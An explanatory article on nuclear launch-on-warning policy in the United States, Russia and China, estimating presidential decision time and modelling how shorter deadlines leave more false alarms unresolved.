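# Launch on warning: how short decision times raise the danger of nuclear false alarms

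## What is launch on warning, and which states keep it as an option?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an enemy attack but before the first enemy warhead explodes. The United States and Russia both keep the option, and the US Defense Department believes China is building the means for it. Planners wanted the option because an attack could destroy missiles in the ground before anyone gave the order to fire them. Critics fear that a false warning could lead a state to fire missiles it cannot call back.

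### The weapons and the sensors

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that carries one or more nuclear warheads to another continent. Its flight between the United States and Russia lasts about 25 to 30 minutes. Some ICBMs travel on heavy vehicles, and others stand in silos, which are hardened underground shafts at known locations that an enemy can target. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can arrive in 15 minutes or less if the submarine fires from near the target. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a government can hold their missiles back without much fear of losing them.

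Both countries also have nuclear bombers, which can turn back after takeoff. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that crews cannot recall or retarget a missile after launch, and that it has no self-destruct mechanism.

Early warning comes from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, radars that track the missiles later in flight, and staff who judge what the sensors report. Military planners call this tactical warning, meaning that the attack is already on its way. Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, for instance by dispersing its forces. A government that fires on strategic warning alone is pre-empting rather than launching on warning, although the same war plan can include both. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan that President Eisenhower approved in 1960,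 had options for pre-emption and for retaliation, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records.

Launch on warning is meant to guard against a disarming first strike, which would destroy so many of a state's weapons, commanders and communications that it could retaliate only weakly. Deterrence depends on the attacker expecting heavy retaliation, so the defender has to decide whether to launch before the attack lands or after.

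### Three moments to retaliate

Launch on warning means firing missiles while the enemy warheads are still in the air. The defender can launch every working missile before the warheads land, but the leader must decide based only on sensor reports and the judgement of the people reading them.

A second option is to wait for the first explosions and then fire immediately. Alan Phillips, a physician writing for the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, worked out a version of this in *No Launch on Warning*. When a warning looked real, the president would decide whether to retaliate if an attack was confirmed, and would give a conditional order. Perhaps half of the launch code would go to the silos at once. The rest would follow only if bomb alarms (instruments near bases and cities that detect nuclear blasts) reported an explosion at the predicted time. Phillips thought the missiles could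 leave within about a minute of the first detonation. If no detonation came, the order would lapse.

Finally, the defender can ride out the attack and then decide how to use the forces that survive. The National Security Archive reports that Soviet officials considered this option, which they called *otvetnyy udar*, because it gave policymakers time to choose how to respond. A state that plans to ride out an attack needs weapons, leaders and communications that will survive it.

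Waiting longer gives leaders better evidence of an attack but puts more of the silo-based force at risk. An explosion confirms that an attack is real more conclusively than any radar return can. American officials were distinguishing between attacks that had landed and attacks that had only been detected before either side had many missiles. In 1958 Robert Fearey of the State Department considered when Washington could consult London before using nuclear weapons. He saw neither time nor need for consultation if bombs were already falling, but thought there "might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate if an attack had been detected and had not yet arrived.

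### Two names for the same launch

The US military usually calls the option launch under attack. In the late 1970s, the official dictionary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, defined this as a launch after tactical warning and "prior to first impact". The Joint Chiefs' definition of launch on warning amounted to the same thing. Phillips notes that military spokespeople have at times denied a policy of launch on warning and claimed one of launch under attack, as if the second meant waiting for impact.

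Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, made a finer distinction. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of the posture, commanders with authority delegated in advance had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though they would not have waited for massive destruction. Strategic Air Command reserved the term "launch under attack" for this delayed response. Others have used it for a launch after both satellites and radars have indicated an attack, and "launch on warning" for a launch based on only one kind of sensor. Phillips considered that distinction too uncertain to rely on. He argued that if the link to one system failed temporarily, commanders would be under great pressure to act on the other.

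The State Department relied on a similar distinction in 2015, when it described launch under attack as based on information from "multiple, independent sensors" and a judgement of the attacker's apparent intent. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the implied certainty misleading, because nobody can be sure that a nuclear attack is under way until a nuclear weapon has exploded. That is correct, but a policy that requires a second kind of sensor is still safer than one that does not, because it makes a mistake less likely. Under both policies the decision comes before the first explosion, and both are launch on warning by the Joint Chiefs' broad definition.

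The terms "high alert" and "hair-trigger alert" also cause confusion. They describe how quickly crews could fire a missile, not what evidence they would need before firing it. American submarines on patrol carry missiles on high alert, but the United States doesn't need to fire those missiles on warning because an enemy cannot easily find the submarines. Silo-based missiles are both on high alert and vulnerable to attack, so the debate about launch on warning is mostly about them.

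### Having the option, planning for it, relying on it

Much of the quarrel over who "has" launch on warning comes from running together three separate things.

A state can launch on warning if its sensors, chain of command and missiles are together fast enough to act before impact. In November 1961 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, assured a senator that 15 minutes' warning would be enough to assess the attack, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch every alert bomber along with some of the early Atlas ICBMs. By his account, the United States already had a limited ability to launch on warning, but he did not want to use it. A witness to a later meeting recalled him furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if avoiding it required a force of 10,000 Minuteman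 missiles.

A state plans for launch on warning when it writes the option into its war plans and trains crews to carry it out. These two steps do not always happen at the same time. Blair recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, but the formal launch-under-attack option entered the American war plan only at the end of the 1970s.

Reliance is the hardest of the three to establish. A state relies on launch on warning if its retaliation would fail, or its leaders believe it would fail, unless it launched its missiles before the attack landed. A critique written inside the Carter administration and published by the National Security Archive accepted that a president could choose to retaliate within minutes, but objected to any policy that would force him to. Under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, on nuclear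 war planning, the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would deliberately leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it would do.

Official American policy is still not to rely on launch on warning. Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of arms control, noted the policy in 2007 in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, but pointed readers to Blair's argument that a command system which might not keep working through an attack pushes the country towards launch on warning anyway. General Lee Butler, who led Strategic Air Command in the early 1990s, agreed with Blair. He said that nuclear planners had built a structure that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Neither Blair nor Butler shows that a president would have given the order, but they give good reason to doubt that the written policy settles whether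 the country relies on launch on warning.

### The United States

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 Minuteman III ICBMs with one warhead each, and another 50 silos that the Air Force keeps "warm" so that it can load stored missiles if needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the same figures. These ICBMs are on high alert and can be launched within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Roughly 970 more warheads are on submarine missiles, though only some of the submarines are on patrol within range of their targets at any time.

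We can therefore be about as certain as this field allows that the United States can launch on warning and has planned to. How prominent the option is in the current plan is secret. George W. Bush warned as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack in planning, but the National Security Archive found that neither president changed the posture. The Biden administration issued new guidance on the use of nuclear weapons in March 2024 and published an unclassified version that November. The guidance directs US forces to be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. Kristensen and colleagues describe what is new in the guidance and mention no change in how quickly the missiles must be able to launch.

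The Trump administration is now revising that guidance. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Robert Kadlec, told a House subcommittee that the department was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" in place of the full Nuclear Posture Review that each administration since 1994 had produced. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's policy office and Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, would carry it out together. Their chiefs, Elbridge Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, previewed the results in Omaha on 5 August. Colby said he feared a regional war that escalated after someone used a few nuclear weapons more than he feared a massive attack on the United States. He wanted more limited options for such a war, which probably means more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons, according to *DOD Officials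 Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026).

Neither man is reported to have discussed prompt launch in Omaha. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Correll spoke of giving the president "decision space", but he meant a wider choice of responses, not more time to decide. Both officials said that declaratory policy, meaning what the government says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons, would not change. The Pentagon does not intend to publish the review, although the law requires the executive branch to send Congress a summary of any changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect. The review was still under way on 2 October, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

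The review could still affect launch on warning indirectly. NBC News reported in August that the review would give less weight to "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces be able to stop an enemy's nuclear weapons from reaching the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) lists the methods as destroying the weapons on the ground, intercepting them in the air, or disabling them by other means. Destroying them on the ground requires striking first or very fast. Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that this requirement encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can reach their silos. If so, dropping it would ease some of the pressure on Russian and Chinese leaders to launch quickly.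 But it is far from clear that the United States is dropping it. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the country would keep its existing damage-limitation capabilities and was only putting off the harder problem of threatening the Russian and Chinese arsenals at the same time.

The Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman III with a new missile, the Sentinel, which will also sit in fixed silos. Kristensen and colleagues do not expect it before about 2033, and they see nothing in its improved design that would ease the problems of launch on warning.

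### Russia

Russia's missiles are as ready to launch as America's. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia deploys about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles, and judge that the missiles in silos and on submarines can be launched within minutes.

Moscow has also been more open than Washington about the circumstances in which it might launch on warning. Its published deterrence policy, last revised in 2024, lists conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. The first is met when Russia receives "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking it or its allies, even if none has exploded. Russia's 2020 policy contained this condition in almost identical words. The 2024 revision added a similar condition for a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and other aerial weapons,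 once Russia has reliable data that they are crossing its border. It also loosened the condition for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, from a threat to the existence of the state to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

This is the firmest official evidence that any government offers on launch on warning, but it states only what Russia permits itself to do. It does not commit the president to launch, and it does not specify how reliable "reliable data" must be. Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match the new text.

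President Putin's remarks in October 2018 at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual policy conference, also strongly suggest a posture of counter-strike on warning, according to the National Security Archive. Blair went further and argued that launch on warning had become central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the country's warning systems improved. This is an expert's inference, and the Archive cautions that Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented and that no definitive information exists on the role launch on warning played in it. Russia's capability is well established and it very probably plans for launch on warning, but how much it relies on this option remains open to argument. Kristensen and colleagues report that Putin could not order a launch alone, because either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must cosign the order.

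### China

China has changed the most. When the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote its report in the mid-2010s, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so it had no forces on alert. Some Chinese officers had begun to argue for an alert force and a warning system.

In its annual report on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025 (introduced in Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*), the Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability (quoted in California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*). The Pentagon likens this to launch on warning and describes it as a counterstrike launched before the enemy's first strike can detonate.

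Several pieces of evidence support that judgement. China's satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre gets the alert in three to four minutes, according to The Washington Times (2025). In December 2024, Chinese crews fired several ICBMs in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that they could launch from multiple silos rapidly. China has also probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with DF-31 missiles, which use solid fuel and so don't need fuelling before launch. The Pentagon considers the loaded silos "very likely intended" for early warning counterstrike, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

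The Pentagon is reasonably confident of what China has built but less so of its purpose. It expects Chinese forces to keep refining and practising the capability for the rest of the decade, but it has not said that Beijing has ordered them to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues note, writing about Russia, that the US military tends to favour worst-case estimates, and the same caution is sensible here. Still, the satellites, silos and rapid firings fit together well, and it is hard to see why a state would put so many missiles in fixed silos and build fast warning for them if it always meant to ride out an attack.

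China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. An early warning counterstrike fits that pledge on paper, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would unintentionally break the pledge by launching first in the belief that it was under attack.

### North Korea and the others

North Korea's September 2022 law on its nuclear forces is alarming, but it is weak evidence that the country keeps launch on warning as an option. The law requires the nuclear forces to strike automatically and immediately, following a prearranged plan, if a hostile attack endangers their command system. It also permits nuclear use when the leadership judges that a nuclear attack is imminent. The first provision addresses the killing or isolation of the leader, and the second allows pre-emption. Neither requires satellites that detect missile launches, and North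 Korea has none that are known outside the country. The law's wording is public, but whether commanders hold standing orders to carry it out is unknown, so the text alone does not justify listing North Korea beside Russia.

In a survey from about ten years ago, the Union of Concerned Scientists listed India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as states that stored their warheads separately, and China as another state with nothing on alert. It thought that Britain and France kept their submarine missiles at lower alert than the United States and Russia did.

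## How many minutes does a leader have, and what uses them up?

An American president facing a Russian ICBM attack would probably have around ten minutes to decide whether to launch before impact. If the missiles came from a submarine near the coast, the president might have two or three minutes, or none. These are estimates, because the US government does not publish the timings. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair traced the launch procedure to the early 1960s, when planners first had to allow for ballistic missiles. Staff have to detect the attack, check it, tell the president, send the order and launch the American missiles before the attacking ones land, so the president has only the time these steps leave.

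The most detailed public timings date from the Cold War. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, divided an attacking missile's flight into steps and gave each a duration. Marsh offered her flight times as reasonable values for discussion, not as official figures.

### From the launch to the president

In Marsh's model, the satellites that watch for rocket plumes flag a possible launch within 30 seconds. A fuller report with the probable launch point and direction follows over the next minute and a half. This takes longer if the system has to rule out a natural heat source or an officer telephones a ground station to check what the screen shows. Computers then need about 30 seconds to label the event a threat or dismiss it.

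The next step is to wait for radar to confirm the launch, because a fault or sunlight that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one on a radar at the same moment. Marsh allowed three to seven minutes for this, depending on the missile's path and on which radar detects it. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, then takes about 30 seconds to declare high or low confidence that the attack is real. By then, six to ten minutes have passed since the launch.

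A second detection doesn't always remove the uncertainty. Marsh noted that four or five missiles can look like 30 when debris surrounds them, and that a satellite and a radar may place the same launch in different spots, so the display shows two launches. A massive attack is easier to recognise than a single missile.

Officers confer while the sensors are still collecting data. Marsh described three conferences, each more senior than the last:

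- Duty officers at any of four command posts can call a Missile Display Conference, in which they compare their screens with what the ground stations report. It takes about two minutes if they agree. Nearly all warnings end here. In 1983 officers held 255 of these conferences to evaluate possible threats, and none led to the next stage.
- A Threat Assessment Conference brings in senior commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They can order precautions, such as preparing bombers to take off. Marsh expected it to last about a minute if radar had already confirmed the launch, and longer if it had not.
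- A Missile Attack Conference brings in the president and takes at least another minute. Marsh reported that nobody had ever called one, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks*, knew of none in the United States by 2013.

Because the conferences overlap with the wait for radar, they add less to the total than their combined length suggests.

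The present procedure has the same outline, as far as outsiders can tell. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes it for a study that Congress required. Human analysts interpret the sensor data and consider whether the international situation makes an attack plausible. Two independent kinds of sensor must agree. A conference then weighs the evidence, and advisers would probably confer among themselves before the president joined. The study gives the time the president would have only as "a limited number of minutes".

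More exact information exists, but much of it is secret. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a missile-warning instruction that Strategic Command issued in 2020. The instruction treats command and control as something to test and assigns numbers to the reliability of the procedures. Hayes notes that Strategic Command withheld parts of the document when releasing it. The public therefore knows the order of the steps fairly well, but has to take most of the durations from sources that are 40 or 50 years old.

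Briefing the president is the hardest step to time. The Japan Times (2017) imagined an officer waking the president at 3 a.m. with the satchel of launch codes and news of 100 Russian ICBMs. *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas, warned that after a complete surprise it could take hours just to assemble the national leadership and establish who was in charge. Communications have improved since then, and Chambers and colleagues found that the people who run the conferences had rewritten their scripts to sound more conversational, but that most of the advisers who would be on the line had very little experience of the process. Presidents may have no more experience than their advisers, as New Politics quotes a retired general, Dan Karbler, who believed that Reagan was the last president to take part in an exercise.

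### From the order to an empty silo

After the president decides, staff must encode and transmit the order. Launch crews must decode it, check that it is genuine and fire. The missiles then have to climb out of reach of the incoming warheads, because a nearby nuclear explosion can destroy them in flight.

McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to format and send the order and another 11 for the crews to carry it out. It deliberately set the 11 minutes to give the slowest crew time to finish, so that no crew would launch before the others were ready. A missile stayed in danger for about two and a half minutes after launch. Blair, who was serving in a Minuteman crew soon afterwards, later told the National Security Archive that the 11-minute figure was out of date and that launching took three minutes at most.

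*The U.S. ICBM Force*, a report for the RAND Corporation by Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975), estimated that with modified procedures, the Minuteman missiles could reach a safe altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. This fits Blair's recollection reasonably well, since three minutes for the crews and two and a half for the climb would leave a minute and a half for sending the order.

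Shorter estimates are common, but they generally count only the time until the missile leaves the silo. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives two minutes for ICBMs. Marsh gave three minutes but thought six more realistic, given the shock, confusion and disbelief of people receiving a real launch order for the first time.

### Two budgets

The table below subtracts the time these steps take from the flight time. It uses Marsh's durations for the warning and RAND's seven minutes for the launch. For each kind of attack, the first column pairs a longer flight with quick radar confirmation, and the second pairs a shorter flight with slow confirmation. All figures are in minutes.

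| Step | ICBM, best case | ICBM, worst case | Nearby SLBM, best case | Nearby SLBM, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| Satellite detection and first report | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Computer evaluation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for radar confirmation | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| NORAD's assessment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Order, launch and climb to safety | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
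| Left for briefing and decision | 17 | 8 | 2 | None (5 too few) |

Marsh's own totals are slightly higher because she allowed only three to six minutes for the launch. She estimated that the president would have 14 to 21 minutes in a 30-minute ICBM attack and zero to three minutes in a 12-minute SLBM attack, before subtracting any time for the conferences.

The time in the bottom row also has to cover waking the president, making the connection and explaining the options. If that took five minutes, which is a guess, the ICBM figures would fall to 12 and three minutes. Most published estimates are in this range. NTI gives the president at most 12 minutes, Blair gave at most ten, and the writer Annie Jacobsen, as summarised in New Politics, gives six. The estimates differ partly because they cover periods with different start and end points.

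The wait for radar is probably the least reliable number in the table. According to the National Security Archive, the radar network of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack, so it would have detected the warheads roughly halfway through their flight. Marsh puts radar confirmation well before that. If confirmation comes 15 minutes before impact, NORAD's assessment and a seven-minute launch leave the president seven and a half minutes to act on a confirmed warning. Staff could use the earlier minutes to wake and brief the president on the satellite report alone, so most of that time would be free for the decision. This is close to Blair's estimate and a better guide than the 17 minutes in the table.

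Barrett and colleagues used a higher figure in a model of accidental war. Under the stricter of their two launch policies, an American president facing an ICBM attack would most likely have about 15 minutes to decide, within a range of eight to 22.5. For an SLBM attack, the most likely time was effectively zero and the maximum was two and a half minutes. Under the looser policy, the times were about 20 minutes for an ICBM attack and three for an SLBM attack. They took these numbers from earlier work by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, so their model adds no new evidence about today's procedures.

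A submarine-launched missile (SLBM) fired from near the American coast could strike Washington long before ICBMs reached the silos, most of which are far inland. In the 1970s Soviet SLBMs were also too inaccurate to destroy silos. McDonnell Douglas worried instead about a "pindown" attack, in which SLBMs would explode above the silo fields to trap the Minuteman missiles until the Soviet ICBMs arrived. The first SLBMs could get there in 10 to 12 minutes, and the Minuteman force needed 19 minutes to launch even if the president decided instantly. But the Soviet Union would have needed about 600 SLBMs close to the American coast to keep up the explosions for 20 minutes, so the plan looks far-fetched.

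The deadline also applies only to silo-based missiles, since submarines at sea could still fire after it passes. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can take as long as he or she likes, and that launching is one possible outcome of the process, not the default.

### The Russian budget

Russian leaders have less time, mainly because of where Western submarines patrol. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) reported that American, British and French submarines in the North Atlantic came within about 2,000 miles of Moscow, so Russian launch procedures had to finish in under 15 minutes. The procedures allowed a few minutes to detect an attack, a few more for the top leaders to decide, and a few to send the launch order. Leaders and missile crews regularly practised to this schedule.

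That schedule sets aside minutes for the decision that may not exist in practice. Barrett and colleagues put a Russian leader's most likely decision time at 11 minutes for an ICBM attack and effectively zero for a submarine missile attack, with a maximum of one minute. The requirement that a second official cosign the order is a useful safeguard, but two people must then be reached and persuaded within the same few minutes.

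### What takes minutes away

Moving a submarine closer to its target shortens the missile's flight. Marsh assumed a launch from about 1,000 miles offshore, and found that with a launch from 500 miles, the American system would leave no time for a decision. This is why there are proposals for countries to keep their submarines away from each other's coasts.

A missile on a depressed trajectory follows a lower, flatter path than usual. This shortens the warning because the missile arrives sooner and ground-based radars detect it later. It also makes the missile less accurate, because the warhead heats up more as it passes through the atmosphere. The loss of accuracy is a serious drawback in an attack on silos but matters much less in an attack on a capital city.

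Cruise missiles fly like small pilotless aircraft. They are much slower than ballistic missiles, but they shorten the warning because they can fly low enough to avoid radar and don't produce the large plume that satellites are designed to detect. Marsh regarded them as the worst case and noted that the United States had no policy for responding to them. More than 30 years later, Chambers and colleagues still thought reliable detection and tracking were many years away. In 2015, the United States had suspended one programme that offered some warning, an elevated radar system.

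The same judgement covered fast weapons that can manoeuvre, which include hypersonic gliders. A rocket carries the glider up, so satellites can detect the launch as usual. The glider then flies lower than a ballistic warhead, which delays radar confirmation. It can also change course, so analysts cannot work out the target from the early part of the flight. The flight need not be shorter than an ICBM's, but late confirmation leaves less time between confirmation and impact.

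An attack on the satellites would not change the flight time either, but it would remove the earliest warning. If the first report came from radar 15 minutes before impact, officers would have to fit the conferences and the briefing into the seven and a half minutes that the president could otherwise spend deciding. Losing the satellites would also reduce confidence in a radar warning, because no independent sensor could confirm it. Russia and China have both developed ways to disrupt or destroy satellites, and Chambers and colleagues point out that a conventional war could damage the warning system before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

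The rules for handling such a loss may lead to an earlier decision. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues cite, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already suggest an attack, so a warning from a single sensor could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. Russian procedures allow an attack signal based on radar alone, although the radars may have to track the missiles for longer and meet a stricter standard. Such rules shorten the wait by several minutes because they allow weaker evidence.

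Chambers and colleagues considered an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Such an attack creates an earlier deadline, because the president may be dead or cut off before the silos are in danger, even though the ICBMs' flight time and the warning of them are unchanged. A president who expected to lose contact with the forces in ten minutes would have ten minutes to decide, however long the missiles took to reach the silos. The United States has tried to reduce this pressure with a legal line of succession, mobile command posts and communications meant to survive an attack, but these help only if the president trusts them.

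### What gives some of them back

Satellites have added more time than anything else. They roughly doubled the radars' warning of a Soviet ICBM attack, to nearly 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive. They added much less warning of attacks from submarines close to shore, whose missiles have short flights. McDonnell Douglas calculated that satellite coverage of Soviet submarine patrol areas, together with faster procedures, could cut the time needed to launch the Minuteman force from 19 minutes to 11 or less. A submarine missile on a depressed trajectory would take about as long to arrive. Earlier detection also helps less if the president insists on waiting for radar.

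Faster crews also leave a leader more time, but by Blair's account their part of the process has already fallen from 11 minutes to three, so no further saving there could be as large. If NTI's figure of two minutes is right, almost nothing is left to cut.

Chambers and colleagues therefore looked mostly at the time before a launch. They recommended closer monitoring of other countries' nuclear forces, which American agencies had let decline since the Cold War, so that unusual activity would stand out. With some notice, advisers could gather, review the options and test their communications before any missile was in the air. They also proposed a crisis handbook, regular exercises for senior officials and better displays of the situation for the president. These measures could save several minutes of explanation when the president has the fewest to spare, though they wouldn't change the flight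 time or the moment of detection. Advance notice also carries a risk, because if officials still weigh evidence as NORAD did in Blair's account, intelligence that an attack may be coming makes them readier to believe the first sensor that reports one.

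## How does a short deadline turn a sensor error into a possible launch?

Warning systems produce false alarms all the time, and officers clear up nearly all within minutes. An alarm becomes dangerous when it lasts longer than the time available to check it. A leader who wants to launch before impact must then decide without knowing whether the attack is real. Shortening the deadline makes this situation much more likely. In the example below, halving the time available multiplies the expected number of unresolved alarms by 12.

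A leader who is prepared to ride out an attack doesn't have to decide whether to launch before the predicted impact. A false alarm ends when the predicted time of impact passes and nothing explodes. In Marsh's example, a warning predicts impact in ten minutes, and if officers are still discussing it after 15 minutes, there was probably no attack. However many false alarms occur, they can cause a launch on warning only if a leader is willing to act before the predicted impact.

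### Alarms that outlast the deadline

Suppose false alarms take y minutes to resolve on average, and officers have w minutes before a leader must decide. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y), where e is about 2.718. Under this distribution, most alarms end quickly and a few take much longer. The chance of resolving an alarm in the next minute doesn't depend on how long officers have already spent on it. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used this formula in one of the few public models of the danger, published in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013).

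In an illustrative case, alarms last two minutes on average and 100 occur each year, so a 30-day crisis would bring about eight. With ten minutes available, the chance that any one alarm outlasts the deadline is about 0.7%, and the expected number of unresolved alarms in the crisis is about 0.06. With five minutes available, the chance rises to about 8% and the expected number to 0.67. Cutting the time from ten minutes to five therefore raises the chance of at least one unresolved alarm during the crisis from about 5% to 49%.

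The table gives the expected number of unresolved alarms in a 30-day crisis for other deadlines, for half as many alarms, and for officers who take twice as long to resolve each one.

| Minutes available | 100 alarms a year, 2 minutes each | 50 alarms a year, 2 minutes each | 100 alarms a year, 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
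| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

Halving the number of alarms halves the danger at every deadline. The deadline has a much stronger effect because it is in the exponent. To make up for a cut from ten minutes to five, engineers would have to eliminate about 92 of every 100 alarms. Halving the average checking time helps as much as doubling the deadline, since only the ratio of w to y matters. Officers who need one minute on average and have five available do as well as officers who need two and have ten. When no time is available, as in some submarine attacks, every alarm is unresolved no matter how fast officers can check.

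Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that they had based their assumption of an exponential distribution on mathematical reasoning, without data on how long real alarms last. If a few alarms are much harder to resolve than the rest, extra minutes help less. Suppose one alarm in 100 takes an average of 20 minutes to resolve and the others still average two. Cutting the deadline from ten minutes to five then multiplies the number of unresolved alarms by seven instead of 12, but nearly twice as many remain unresolved at ten minutes as under the original assumption. The deadline still matters a great deal, though no realistic deadline gives officers enough time to resolve the hardest cases.

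### How often a serious alarm is real

An unresolved alarm doesn't oblige anyone to launch. The leader also has to judge how likely the alarm is to be real, which depends on both how often attacks happen and how good the sensors are.

Suppose the system produces two serious false alarms a year and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years there would be 2,000 false alarms and, on average, one real attack. Even if the sensors never missed an attack, only about one serious alarm in 2,000 would be real. A president who knew nothing else about an alarm should assume that it was false.

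A serious alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. If the chance of attack during a 30-day crisis is 1%, the expected number of real alarms is 0.01. The expected number of false alarms is still 0.16, because the sensors are no worse than before. About one serious alarm in 17 would then be real.

Suppose a further piece of evidence then arrives, a radar report that is 100 times more likely to appear during a real attack than during a false alarm. It would raise the chance that the attack is real from 1 in 2,000 to about 5% in peacetime, and from 1 in 17 to about 86% in the crisis. A president who launched on that evidence in the crisis would be wrong about one time in seven, though many leaders would regard 86% as near certainty.

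The least reliable number in this calculation is the chance of attack, because nobody can measure it. A president who put it at 10% for the month instead of 1% would conclude that a serious alarm had more than a one-in-three chance of being real, even before hearing from a second sensor. Misjudging the enemy's intentions therefore leads the president to misjudge the alarm. Advisers could challenge the president's estimate if they had an hour, but they are unlikely to manage it in five minutes.

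### What a crisis does to the evidence

It makes sense to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, but the procedures may also require less evidence then, which is dangerous. Under the NORAD rules that Blair described, intelligence that an enemy had hostile intentions could substitute for a second sensor. Tension would then count twice, by making commanders more willing to believe an alarm and by supplying half of the formal proof.

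Marsh pointed out that no rule can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. A stricter standard of evidence lowers the risk of a mistaken launch but raises the risk that a state will fail to respond to a real attack in time. Commanders usually worry more about a mistaken launch in peacetime and a missed attack in a crisis. Marsh also expected the warning system's complexity to make mistakes worse once forces were on alert, because there would be more activity to misread.

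Lower standards also make many more alarms dangerous. Barrett and colleagues assumed that in calm periods, only alarms serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders, could go on to reach the president. NORAD held fewer than one of these a year on average between 1977 and 1983. They assumed that in a crisis, any lower-level alarm still unresolved at the deadline could count as a serious one. They treated such alarms as similar to the unexplained sensor failures that NORAD was prepared to read as enemy action during a crisis. NORAD held conferences on about 143 lower-level alarms a year, more than 150 times the number of Threat Assessment Conferences.

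For these reasons, analysts think most of the danger falls in short periods. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman judges that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis carried more than 10% of all the risk of nuclear war between 1955 and 2021, though it made up only 0.13% of that time. His judgement covers all causes of war, but it is consistent with false alarms being more dangerous when tension is high.

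Two forces that watch each other can also reinforce each other's errors. Phillips described how this happens in an essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group. One side receives a false alarm and raises the readiness of its nuclear forces while officers check it. The other side detects this and takes precautions of its own. The first side then detects those precautions, which seem to be independent evidence that an attack is coming, even though its own reaction to the false alarm caused them.

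Each side's preparations could plausibly alarm the other over hours or days, but there is hardly time for this during a single ICBM flight, when intelligence staff would have only a few minutes to notice, interpret and report them. An alarm on one day could lead both sides to disperse their forces, and each would then need less evidence to take an unrelated sensor fault the next day for an attack. Neither side would have time to see whether the other's preparations led to anything before deciding what the new alarm meant.

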